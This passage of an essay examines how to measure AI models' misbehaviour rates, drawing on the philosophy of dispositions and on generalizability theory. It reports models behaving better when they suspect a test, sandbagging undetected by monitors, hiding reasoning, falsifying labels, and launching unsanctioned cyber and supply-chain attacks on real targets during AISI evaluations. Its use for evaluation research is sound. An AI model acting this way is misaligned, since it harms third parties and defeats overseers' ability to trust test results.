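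The experiment scored a single reply, so it gave little credit to a model that would ask about the user's situation and give better advice afterwards. It also did not cover products that remember earlier conversations.

Developers sometimes deliberately make a model's behaviour depend on the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to apply stricter limits on topics such as eating disorders when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. OpenAI also trained it to refuse more when the system has flagged a user as potentially high-risk. The company tested teenage safety with these protections in place, so the scores do not cover teenagers whom the system mistakes for adults. The misbehaviour rate for teenagers as a group depends partly on how often the system makes that mistake.

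### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter suggests, as a rule of thumb, that this awareness should distort measures of propensity more than measures of capability. Knowing that a physics question is a test doesn't help anyone answer it, but knowing that someone is testing your honesty may change what you do. The rule has exceptions, because a model can fail a capability test on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra seemed able to do this without alerting monitors built to catch it, at least when told to.

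The newsletter also argues that the wording of a test can influence a model that doesn't suspect it is being tested. Its example is a traveller who asks whether to choose an elephant trek or a sanctuary in Thailand. Texts that compare the two come mostly from animal advocates, so a model might recommend the sanctuary just by continuing a familiar pattern. Its answer would then show little about how it would plan a whole trip when nobody raised the subject. The argument rests on one question and a web search, but it means that hiding the signs of a test may not be enough to make the test realistic.

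The signs of a test are part of the context c, and the model recognises them with some probability a. If its misbehaviour rate is r₁ when it suspects a test and r₀ when it does not, then

r(c) = a · r₁ + (1 − a) · r₀.

The next table uses invented numbers and assumes that the model mistakes 1% of real use for a test.

| Behaviour (invented) | Rate when it suspects a test | Rate when it does not | Share of test runs recognised | Rate in the test | Rate in real use |
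|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same either way | 1% | 1% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Better when suspicious | 0.1% | 2% | 50% | 1.05% | 1.98% |
| Better when suspicious | 0.1% | 2% | 95% | 0.20% | 1.98% |
| Worse when suspicious | 3% | 0.1% | 50% | 1.55% | 0.13% |

A model that behaves better when it suspects a test, and recognises 95% of test runs as tests, misbehaves ten times as often in real use as in the test. Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" if it disappears under the conditions that would reveal it. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour. A model that treats a simulation as a game in which nobody gets hurt might misbehave twelve times as often in the test as in real use.

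A model's awareness that it is being tested can change while the test stays the same. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. In a model with the rates in the second row, 0.1% when it suspects a test and 2% when it does not, such a rise would lower the measured rate from 1.96% to 1.61%. The developer would see an 18% improvement, even though neither of the model's two rates had changed.

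Discarding the runs in which the model recognised the test may not solve the problem, because those runs may involve different situations from the rest. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. The share was especially high in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with great autonomy, so discarding those transcripts would remove many of the scenarios that matter most.

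### How evaluators measure awareness

The simplest method is to ask the model whether it thinks it is in a test. Evaluators also have to ask about real conversations, since a model that always answers yes would otherwise seem perfectly aware. The question can plant a suspicion that the model did not have during the task. The model may also answer inaccurately. Similarly, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating in its cyber-security tests, every model it checked had attempted to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

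Another method is to read the *chain of thought*, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. At a high reasoning setting, Apollo Research found expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. The figure for Astra was 50.6% at its maximum setting, so comparisons between models have to hold the amount of reasoning constant. The type of task matters too, since OpenAI found awareness in only 9.6% of Astra's runs when it simulated the company's own coding work.

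In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo warns that low rates like Astra's are not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model's awareness of being tested was high and testing lasted only three days. The awareness Astra expressed could hardly explain a difference this large. If it recognised half of the runs as tests and misbehaved only in the others, its rate in the others would still be only 0.34%. But if it recognised 99% of the runs as tests and usually did not say so, its rate in the remaining 1% could be as high as 17%. Apollo could not read Sol's chain of thought, so it could not tell whether Sol was any less suspicious of being tested.

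A model could realistically be aware that it is being tested without saying so. AISI found that models often cheated without reasoning about it in their chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write down incriminating information.

A model can also mention a test without changing its behaviour. OpenAI therefore distinguishes *metagaming*, any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, from *oversight gaming*, in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Another model reads the chain of thought and decides which label applies. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement does not establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour, because it relies on interpreting the chain of thought.

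Changing the cues that suggest a test gives better evidence of whether they affect a model's behaviour. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly stating in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real and let the model continue. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions, so its stated belief in a simulation does not seem to have been the only reason for the attack. But this was a single incident, and a model may doubt evidence that evaluators insert. Edits can also change more than apparent realism, for example by making the possible victims more prominent.

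Evaluators who have access to a model's activations can try to change directly whether it recognises a test. They look for a direction that separates test prompts from real ones, then weaken it and see whether behaviour changes. But test prompts also tend to be tidier and more dramatic than real ones, so the direction may reflect style rather than recognition of a test. Weakening it may also disturb other abilities, much as restoring a "harmfulness" direction made the models Gupta and colleagues studied stop using tools. If behaviour does not change, the evaluators may have found the wrong direction.

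### Attacks outside the scope of a test

In two sets of AISI tests, agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The results show how closely a rate depends on the configuration in which it was measured.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cyber-security challenge in a simulated network. AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous activity. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none of the 44 with the other five models.

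The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. If they had been, the 95% intervals would be roughly 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and 0.5% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The true uncertainty is larger, and the 19 actions are not 19 separate pieces of evidence.

The set-up probably raised the rates. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks agents could attack and some systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. These faults do not fully explain the unsanctioned actions, since agents also took them in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

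AISI has been unable to determine how far the agents thought they were in a fictional scenario. In reasoning quoted by iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an agent concluded that the software site GitHub was "genuinely real" but apparently thought the developers there were part of the evaluation. A yes-or-no measure of awareness would misdescribe an agent that recognised only part of its situation.

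AISI then built a simulation to study this kind of behaviour without risk to real systems. On 28 September 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in the simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The cyber classifiers were off during these runs.

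A small change in the instructions greatly reduced Astra's attacks outside the scope. OpenAI's system card, published earlier that month, gives AISI's results for two versions of the task. Astra attacked outside the scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% is less than half of the 29.2% that AISI published later. Different scenarios, settings or counting rules could explain the gap, so neither figure should be quoted as Astra's general rate of attack.

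The simulated user also mattered. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An attentive person could have refused, so the attack rate might be much lower under close supervision.

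Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it had worked out that the targets were fake, the simulation would overstate the danger, as in the last row of the table of invented rates. AISI does not assume this, because models in earlier incidents had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

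Another test reverses the ranking of the two OpenAI models in AISI's simulation, where Astra looked far worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and placed an easier but unauthorised target nearby. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the unauthorised target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Both tests give an agent a very hard hacking task and measure whether it goes beyond its instructions. The profiles of real models can therefore cross, like those of the invented Models A and B, even within one narrow kind of work.

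These percentages do not measure how often the models attack anyone in ordinary use. Most users do not set an agent a nearly impossible hacking task, and the public versions run with safeguards that AISI had disabled. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. The rates are more directly relevant to laboratories and evaluators, who routinely run agents with filters off and broad access, as in the July runs. AISI has since decided to stop granting internet access by default and to require staff to justify it for each evaluation.

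## Are claims about a model's dispositions well defined?

In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its instructions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but in OpenAI's ExploitGym test, Sol did so more often. Even if both results are accurate, it is unclear whether Astra is more disposed than Sol to make such attacks, or what would settle the question.

Philosophers have met the same difficulty with much simpler things, such as glasses and wires. They use *disposition* to mean a property that concerns what a thing would do under certain conditions, so a glass can be fragile even if it never breaks.

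### The simple conditional analysis

David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), set out the definition that most people would try first, the *simple conditional analysis*:

a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M were C the case.

A glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break if someone struck it. The word "would" is essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes Rudolf Carnap's earlier attempt to do without it. Under his rule, something put in water is soluble if and only if it dissolves, which doesn't settle whether a sugar lump that stays dry is soluble. A similar rule for models wouldn't settle what a model is disposed to do in contexts where nobody has run it.

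Chance complicates the definition. If a model misbehaves in 30% of its outputs in some context, the claims that it would misbehave there and that it would not are both false. Turyn's *On dispositional masks* discusses a fair coin, which has a probabilistic disposition to land heads because the toss and the coin's structure are together enough for a 50% chance. Nothing has interfered with the coin when it lands tails. Each misbehaviour rate r(c) can likewise count as a probabilistic disposition, so one clean output in a context with a 30% rate needs no special explanation.

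Lewis called the simple analysis "Simple indeed – but false". He credited C. B. Martin with refuting it, and other philosophers have added different kinds of counterexamples.

### Finks, masks and mimickers

Martin imagined a dead wire connected to an *electro-fink*, a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and then makes the wire live. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, so it is live according to the simple analysis, but it is actually dead. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor comes near.

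A model that behaves better when it recognises a test resembles the wire on the reversed device, because testing removes the behaviour the evaluator is looking for. A model that misbehaves in simulations because it takes them for games resembles the wire on the original device. The match is loose in both cases. Martin's device alters the wire, but a test changes only a model's activations and leaves its weights the same. The device is also separate from the wire, while the mechanism that recognises a test is part of the model. A company that detected test-like requests and secretly sent them to a better-behaved model would be a closer match.

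Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition can have a fink inside the object itself. Sungho Choi imagines an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass and another built-in property that would remove that microstructure if the object were struck. He argues that this object is not fragile. Several philosophers reject his view, and Turyn gives drunkenness as an example of a state inside a person that interferes with what the person can do. For a model that misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test, both sides would predict the same misbehaviour in real use. They would disagree only about whether to call the model disposed to misbehave in general, or disposed to misbehave when nothing suggests a test.

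Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described *masks*. A fragile glass packed well enough to survive a blow is still fragile, but the packing interrupts the process that leads from the blow to the break. An output filter works in much the same way when it stops a harmful answer from reaching the user, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

A mask does not have to work every time. In Turyn's example, bubble wrap lowers a glass's chance of breaking from 10% to 1%. Turyn proposes to identify a mask by comparing two sets of cases in which the glass falls, one of them with the wrap always in place. Evaluators can do the same by running identical requests with a filter on and off. If 2% of a model's answers are harmful and the filter stops 95% of those, harmful answers reach users 0.1% of the time, and the filter is a mask even though it sometimes fails. The comparison with bubble wrap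 fits agents less well, because an agent may notice that something blocked its action and try another route. The filter then changes what the model does next as well as what gets through.

In a *mimicker* case, a thing lacks a disposition but seems to show it. A. D. Smith gave early examples, and Lewis's is the best known. In Lewis's example, a man who hates styrofoam hears the distinctive sound a styrofoam dish makes when struck, comes in and tears the dish apart. The dish would therefore break if struck, even though it is not disposed to.

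Role-play can look similar. A model that plays a liar at the user's request produces false statements without deceiving anybody. Lewis excluded the styrofoam dish by requiring that a fragile thing break through a direct and standard process. That reply is harder to use for models because there is no agreed standard process for them. If the persona selection model is right, the model is enacting a character both when it answers honestly as the default Assistant and when it answers falsely as the liar. The comparison with the dish also fails when the role-play has effects outside the conversation. An agent that transfers money while playing a thief has still transferred the money, and weapon instructions are as useful from a fictional chemist as from the Assistant. Whether role-play merely imitates a misbehaviour therefore depends on which misbehaviour the evaluator is measuring.

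### Lewis's repair and more specific conditions

Lewis tried to save the conditional by adding an *intrinsic* property, one that a thing shares with any exact duplicate, whatever their surroundings. On his version, a thing is disposed to do M in C if it has some intrinsic property B that, together with C, would cause M if C occurred and the thing kept B for long enough. A live wire connected to the reversed electro-fink still counts as live, since it would conduct if it kept its free electrons.

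In a language model, B would have to be something narrower than the weights, such as whatever drives the misbehaviour when the model does not suspect a test. A model keeps its weights during a test anyway, so if B were the weights, the clause about keeping B would make no difference, and the verdict on a model that behaves well in every test it recognises would not change. Researchers who suppress signs of test recognition in a model's activations are in effect trying to hold this narrower property fixed.

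Masks cause more trouble for Lewis's version, because the packed glass keeps its molecular structure when it falls and still does not break. Lewis responded by making the condition more specific, so that the glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*. Choi and Lars Gundersen treat all the counterexamples this way and keep the simple analysis. For a model, the condition might be "when asked for a synthesis route inside DrugAgent, with no filter and no sign of a test". Evaluators can always add such detail, and a complete description of the context is c.

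One problem with the method is that infinitely many things could mask a disposition, as Stephen Mumford pointed out, so nobody can list them all. A general clause such as "under normal conditions" risks becoming empty if "normal" means only that nothing stops the glass from breaking. "Under ideal conditions" would make too many things count as fragile, since even a sheet of paper would break under conditions ideal for breaking it. A similar clause would make nearly every model count as disposed to help with crimes, because persona jailbreaks often succeed.

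In *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), David Manley and Ryan Wasserman argue that even a precise condition can give the wrong answer about whether an object has a disposition. They imagine a sturdy concrete block with an "Achilles' heel": it breaks only if it lands on one particular corner, at one angle and with one force. If the definition of fragility happens to specify those circumstances, which may be perfectly ordinary ones for breaking things, the block counts as fragile. Similarly, if a model refuses everything except one oddly worded request, a benchmark containing that wording would misrepresent it. The reverse can also happen. A crystal glass might survive one exact kind of fall and break in all the others, and a model can pass a single benchmark and fail almost everywhere else.

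### A suitable proportion of cases

A single conditional can't capture degrees of fragility because it is either true or false. Manley and Wasserman therefore replace it with many conditionals. A *C-case* is a precise way for condition C to occur, such as a fall from one metre onto a surface of a given hardness. On their account, a thing is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the C-cases. The crystal glass would break in enough of them to count as fragile, but the concrete block would not. One thing is more fragile than another if it would break in more of the C-cases.

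The account needs care where chance is involved. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, imagines a plate that has a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of fall. It is not strictly true of any kind of fall that the plate *would* break, so the plate satisfies none of the account's conditionals and would not count as fragile. Manley and Wasserman suggest replacing "would break" with "would probably break". Vetter prefers to describe each case completely, including how the chance event turns out, and then count the cases in which the plate breaks.

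These two proposals correspond to different statistics about a model. Vetter counts complete cases, which gives the overall rate R(π), because a context with a 30% rate contributes misbehaviour in 30% of its cases. Counting the kinds of case in which the model would probably misbehave gives the share of contexts with r(c) above one half. Of the two invented models from the start, one misbehaves 1% of the time in every context and the other always misbehaves in 1% of contexts. Both score 1% on Vetter's count, but on the other count the first scores 0% and the second 1%. Manley and Wasserman acknowledge that a higher chance of breaking should count for more when comparing degrees of fragility, which favours the overall rate.

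"Suitable" is also vague. Vetter asks what the proportion has to be suitable for, and gives rough figures to show how far it can vary. A fragile glass might break in 70% of the cases in which it falls, but in less than 1% of all situations, because it spends most of its time in a cupboard. Similarly, if a model lies in 70% of conversations where a user asks about a mistake it has made, and such conversations are 1% of all its conversations, these lies occur in 0.7% of the total. Both figures describe the same behaviour, but on their own they give very different impressions of the model.

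### Counting cases takes a measure

A glass can fall in infinitely many ways, so nobody can find a proportion by counting. Manley and Wasserman hope for a *measure*, a rule that assigns a size to each set of cases. Their example is a line from 1 to 100 metres. The stretches from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 100 both contain infinitely many points, but in some sense the second contains more.

We can make this precise by measuring length, which gives the first stretch about 1% of the line. But if we count equal ratios as equal distances, as we do for musical pitch, the first stretch makes up log 2/log 100, or about 15%. The points are the same in both cases, and there is no purely mathematical reason to prefer one measure over the other.

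Even for text inputs, a useful proportion needs weights that favour some contexts over others. Those weights are the context distribution π. A model accepts only a limited number of tokens at once, so an evaluator could in principle give every possible input equal weight. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish, so the result would describe how the model responds to noise. Philosophers who analyse dispositions as proportions therefore face the same choice as an evaluator selecting test items. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a similar worry about Manley and Wasserman's account, that cases closer to what actually happens may deserve more weight and that the weights may also shift with the conversation.

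Vetter, in *Dispositions without Conditionals*, proposes a way to avoid the infinite sets. She drops the triggering condition from the definition of a disposition, so a fragile thing is one that can easily break, whatever the cause. It can easily break if it breaks in a larger proportion of the relevant cases than other things do, even if that proportion is small. To measure the proportion, she would choose a finite set of cases whose circumstances vary as much as possible.

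Vetter uses an example of two people to explain why the variety of triggering situations matters. Ann gets angry only, and always, when somebody shouts at her. Betty sometimes gets angry when people shout, stare, ask her to wait or fail to bring the dessert she wanted. Even if the two are angry equally often, Vetter thinks we would call Betty more irascible, partly because her anger is harder to avoid. Similarly, an operator can more easily block a model's misbehaviour if it has a single trigger.

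Variety still doesn't determine the weights, because someone has to decide what counts as a different kind of circumstance. The next table uses the rates of two invented models. Model A misbehaved 8 times per 100,000 turns in chat, 100 times in role-play and 500 times in agent runs. Model B's rates were 25, 25 and 60. The table assumes that each model's rate in chat is the same for every subject.

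| Weights | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| By use (90% chat, 8% role-play, 2% agent runs) | 25.2 | 25.7 |
| Equal for chat, role-play and agent runs | 202.7 | 36.7 |
| Equal for 50 subjects of chat, role-play and agent runs | 19.2 | 25.7 |

Once chat is split into more than 30 subjects, A looks safer than B. Vetter accepts some vagueness, as long as the candidate sets agree wherever we have firm intuitions. They probably agree about glasses and bricks, but they may disagree about two language models with crossing profiles.

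Vetter also distinguishes words that apply only if something happens in a sufficient proportion of cases from words that apply if it happens in just one. A steel bridge is breakable, because it can break, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, one successful jailbreak proves that a model is *jailbreakable*, but not that it is prone to give harmful answers.

### "Deceptive" and "deceives when C"

The Stanford Encyclopedia separates *conventional* dispositions, which have simple names such as "fragile", from *canonical* ones, whose names state a condition and a result, such as "breaks when struck". Lewis proposed translating a conventional term into one or more canonical dispositions and then analysing those. Alan Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* argues that finks refute the simple conditional as an account of conventional terms but not of canonical ones.

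The distinction removes the apparent conflict between the two tests of Astra and Sol. "Attacks an unauthorised target in AISI's simulation" and "attacks an unauthorised target beside a very hard ExploitGym problem" are canonical descriptions, each with its own measured rate, so Astra can have the higher rate in one and Sol in the other. "Prone to unauthorised attacks" is a conventional description, which has no definite rate until somebody specifies which canonical dispositions it covers and how to weight them.

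Many dispositions that we name with a single word cover several more specific ones. A fragile thing, for example, may break when struck, twisted or shaken. Philosophers call such dispositions *multi-track*. Deceptiveness seems to be multi-track too, since it might include lying about facts, hiding mistakes and deliberately doing badly on a test. A model could do one of these often and never do the others.

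Some terms for dispositions leave out who is affected. "Poisonous" usually means poisonous to humans, and being poisonous to dogs is a different disposition. "Gives unsafe advice" has the same gap, since Kempermann and colleagues found that the same answer can be safe for one user and dangerous for another. Anyone reporting a rate of unsafe advice therefore has to specify the users whose safety it concerns.

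### Ability and "if it tried"

Philosophers also use conditionals to explain what people are able to do. G. E. Moore held that someone could have acted otherwise if she would have done so had she chosen to. The Conditional Analysis of Model Abilities (CAMA) adapts this idea to language models. According to CAMA, a model is able to do a task if there are some background conditions, such as a suitable prompt and sampling method, under which its outputs reliably succeed across many instances of the task when they are best explained as aimed at the task.

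Whether a model's behaviour is "aimed at the task" can be tested through behaviour, without assuming desires or consciousness. If a model is adding when it answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model instructed to answer "57" to everything fails this test. Its answer to the original question is correct by coincidence and is not evidence that it can add.

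To apply CAMA, an evaluator collects outputs under several sets of background conditions, discards any outputs that were not attempts at the task, and measures how often the rest succeed. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 chemistry questions, attempts 60 and gets 54 right. Its raw score is 54%, but it succeeds in 90% of its attempts. The evaluator would judge ability by the second figure, though less confidently if the model had attempted only a few questions. Under CAMA, safety training can make harmful answers rarer without removing the knowledge behind them, because the model attempts harmful tasks less often but would still usually succeed if it tried.

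The analysis has a known weak point. If, after training, no prompt could make a model attempt hate speech, the model would seem to have lost the ability to produce it, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. A person can be in the same position if trying to dance makes her too nervous to dance. One amendment is to check whether she could do something else that would usually result in her dancing.

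Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, argues that having an ability means succeeding in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations. She rejects both the simple conditional account and the view that an ability is just a restricted kind of possibility. Her account allows abilities to come in degrees, as Manley and Wasserman's does for dispositions, and it requires a choice of which situations are relevant. Jaster notes that some people can do a handstand, but very few can do one while drunk. Similarly, an evaluator who says that a model can write working exploits has to decide whether the claim covers writing them without internet access or with a poor scaffold.

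"If it tried" helps with capability because it removes cases in which failure says nothing about skill. In the notation of misbehaviour rates, let t(c) be the probability that the model attempts the misbehaviour in context c, and s(c) the probability that an attempt succeeds. Ignoring accidents,

r(c) = t(c) · s(c).

A model that attempts a cyberattack in 2% of runs and succeeds in 90% of its attempts carries out a successful attack in 1.8% of runs. A model that attempts one in 20% of runs and succeeds in 9% of its attempts has the same overall rate, but it is less skilled and tries more often. If an upgrade raised the second model's success rate per attempt to 90% and it still made attempts in 20% of runs, its overall rate would rise to 18%.

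Capability mostly concerns s(c) under the conditions that suit the model best, while propensity mostly concerns t(c), weighted by how often each context occurs. Adding "if it tried" to a claim about propensity would assume what the evaluator wants to measure. Nearly any fluent model would deceive people if it tried, including one that never tries.

The idea of an attempt is still useful for deciding what counts as misbehaviour, because a false answer may be a lie or a mistake. An evaluator can vary what the model knows, or what it would gain from the user's false belief, and see whether the answer changes as it would if the model were trying to deceive. This makes the grader's verdict h more accurate, but it doesn't determine the weights.

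### Stated weights, or a word like "tall"

One response is that claims about a model's dispositions are well defined once the speaker states the contexts, their weights and the grading rule. "Model A misbehaves in 25.2 of every 100,000 turns at these weights" is true or false even if nobody has measured it.

The best objection is that a claim about a model's average behaviour over chosen contexts does not describe a disposition. Turyn notes that people use dispositions both to predict and to explain. For example, they predict that a fragile glass will break if it falls, and they explain that it broke because it was fragile. An average over chosen contexts does not explain why a model deceived someone, and it gives no reason to expect deception in a context that differs from all those in the average.

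The claim still predicts the expected share of misbehaviour in new contexts drawn from the same distribution, including contexts nobody has run. Explaining the misbehaviour takes more evidence, such as signs of a common cause within the model. But if the definition required a common cause, nobody could describe a model's behaviour before finding one. People could tell which substances were soluble long before they understood why they dissolved.

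Another response treats "deceptive" as context-sensitive, like "tall". A man of 1.80 metres may be tall for a gymnast and short for a basketball player, but people don't conclude that height is ill defined. Claims about dispositions work similarly. In an example Turyn discusses, an interior designer says that a television set is disposed to break when dropped, and a construction worker says that it is not. Both can be correct because they assume different surroundings. On this view, a speaker can call a model deceptive without explicitly specifying π, and comparisons between models remain useful.

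Changing the weights given to different contexts can change which of two models misbehaves more, whereas the standard for "tall" never affects which of two people is taller, because everybody measures height on the same scale. "More deceptive than" is closer to "more athletic than", which may have no answer for a sprinter and a swimmer until somebody names the events.

A defender can reply that many comparisons are still well defined, because the weights affect the ranking only when each model is safer than the other in some contexts. Even then, a conversation may make the weights clear enough. For example, two engineers choosing a model for agent runs both know what they mean by "safer". This reply works well for such conversations, but scores published in a document released with a model need explicit weights. The document's readers use the model for coding, companionship and medical advice,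 and they share no unstated weights.

### The model or the deployed system

A third response is that only complete deployed systems have such dispositions, and models do not. Weights only score possible next pieces of text, and other software turns those scores into behaviour. In the chemistry tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.2 gave harmful help 2% of the time without a scaffold and 72% of the time inside DrugAgent. On this view, these are two systems with two dispositions, and it is a mistake to ask for GPT-5.2's own disposition.

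Turyn distinguishes a glass, which is disposed to break when dropped, from the package of glass and bubble wrap, which is not. Some dispositions also seem to depend on an object's surroundings. In an example that Vetter takes from Jennifer McKitrick, a city's vulnerability to attack depends partly on defences outside its borders. What counts as "the model" is also partly a convention. CAMA identifies a language model with the function that its weights compute, but allows evaluators to treat other software as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation.

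The strongest objection to the view that only complete systems have dispositions is that changing the weights alone can change the results. DrugAgent had a large effect on GPT-5.2 but did not raise GPT-6-Luna's rate when there was no jailbreak, so something about the models must account for the difference. Models also move between systems. A company may switch off a filter, a customer may build a new scaffold, or a thief may copy the weights. On that view, nobody could say what the customer or thief had acquired until they had built a system with it.

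For a fixed grader and a fully specified context, r(c) depends only on the weights, so two exact copies of a model have the same profile wherever they run. Defenders of the system view can answer that each of the comparisons above is still between systems, and that a different scaffold might reverse the ranking. That is true of the ranking at any one set-up, but a model's profile covers all of them. GPT-5.2's profile includes both the 2% and the 72%, much as a glass is disposed both to break on concrete and to survive a fall onto a mattress.

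The profile can therefore belong to the model, even by Lewis's strict standard, which counts only properties that exact duplicates share. The overall rate in use belongs to a deployment, because it depends on π and on what happens to the model's outputs afterwards. A filter that removes 95% of harmful answers lowers the rate at which they reach users, but anyone who copies the weights without the filter gets the original profile.

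## Is there a stable trait behind the variation?

Nobody can measure a model's misbehaviour rate in every context, so evaluators measure it in a few and use the results to predict the rest. This works only if a model that misbehaves less than other models in the tested contexts usually does so in new ones too. Psychologists spent decades studying whether differences between people persist across situations in the same way.

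### The debate over human personality

Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* challenged the idea that broad traits, such as honesty, explain most of what people do. Behaviour varies a lot between situations, so one honest act is a poor predictor of honesty in the next situation. Seymour Epstein replied that psychologists should average over many acts before looking for traits. According to *Change is Hard* (2026), a study of how people play different games, Epstein found that people look far more consistent across situations once researchers combine many instances of their behaviour.

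In 2001 William Fleeson proposed reconciling both observations by describing a trait as a distribution of momentary states. A sociable person is sometimes withdrawn, but spends more time being sociable than most people do. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), stable differences between people typically account for only 20% to 40% of the variation in how they express the Big Five traits.

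In 1995, Mischel and Yuichi Shoda looked for the stability in *if-then* patterns. One employee argues with her boss but gives way to her juniors, another does the opposite, and both do so year after year. Their average assertiveness may be identical, yet a colleague who knows the two patterns can predict well how each will behave.

In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) apply this idea to AI with the motto "Consistency is not invariance". They ran a sceptical and an earnest character on the same model. When a user complained about a coworker who took credit for the user's work, both characters recommended a calm, direct conversation, but only the sceptical one added conditions, such as documenting the evidence before going to a manager. The detailed comparison covers only two prompts, so it illustrates what an if-then pattern might look like in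 a model but doesn't establish one.

If models have broad traits, a model's average behaviour predicts how it will compare with other models in new contexts. If they have if-then patterns, the average can mislead, but a profile of the model's behaviour in each relevant kind of context still predicts what it will do. Models may also have neither, in which case even a careful profile would fail to predict behaviour on the next set of prompts.

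### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how well an average over some conditions would hold under other conditions of the same kind. It splits the variation in scores into parts with different causes. Two parts matter most here. The *variance between models* is the spread of the models' long-run averages over all contexts. The *model-by-context variance* measures how far models' scores in particular contexts depart from what those averages would predict, for example when a generally safe model does unusually badly in agent runs.

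If every model faces the same n contexts, the *generalizability coefficient* is

G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × context)/n].

The formula leaves out sampling error from the limited number of outputs in each context, which would add another term to the denominator. Dividing by n expresses Epstein's argument that departures in different contexts partly cancel when an evaluator averages them.

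Suppose the variance between models is 1 and the model-by-context variance is 12. The models' average misbehaviour rates then have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the departures in single contexts have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. With four contexts, G = 1/(1 + 12/4) = 0.25. Raising G to 0.8 takes 48 contexts, since 1/(1 + 12/48) = 0.8.

G is also roughly the expected correlation between the models' averages on two separately drawn sets of n contexts. If the averages follow a normal distribution, a model that beats another on four contexts will beat it again on four new ones about 58% of the time. With 48 contexts in each set, the figure is about 80%.

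Even a reliable average can be a poor predictor of behaviour in a single context. In the same example, the average over 48 contexts correlates at 0.25 with the rate in one new context, and of two models, the one with the better average would do better there about 58% of the time. Epstein's claim about averages and Mischel's claim about single situations can therefore both be right.

G only concerns how models compare with one another. *Propensity Inference* (2026) finds that threats and conflicts between goals make models more likely to take unsanctioned actions. If such a context raised every model's rate by the same amount, neither the ranking nor G would change. But a regulator checking whether a model's rate is below a fixed limit also has to consider which contexts the test happened to include. The *absolute* coefficient, Φ, therefore counts the variance between contexts as error too.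 If that variance were 28 in the example, Φ with four contexts would be 1/(1 + 40/4), or about 0.09.

Adding test items helps little if they all come from the same few contexts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) gives an extreme example with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. It compared probe scores for four models under 36 versions of the surrounding prompt, and differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the reported score. With one prompt version and one sample of items, G was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to just 0.021, while unlimited prompt versions would raise it to 0.541. Four models are too few for precise estimates, but a difference this large shows that extra testing effort should go into varying the prompt.

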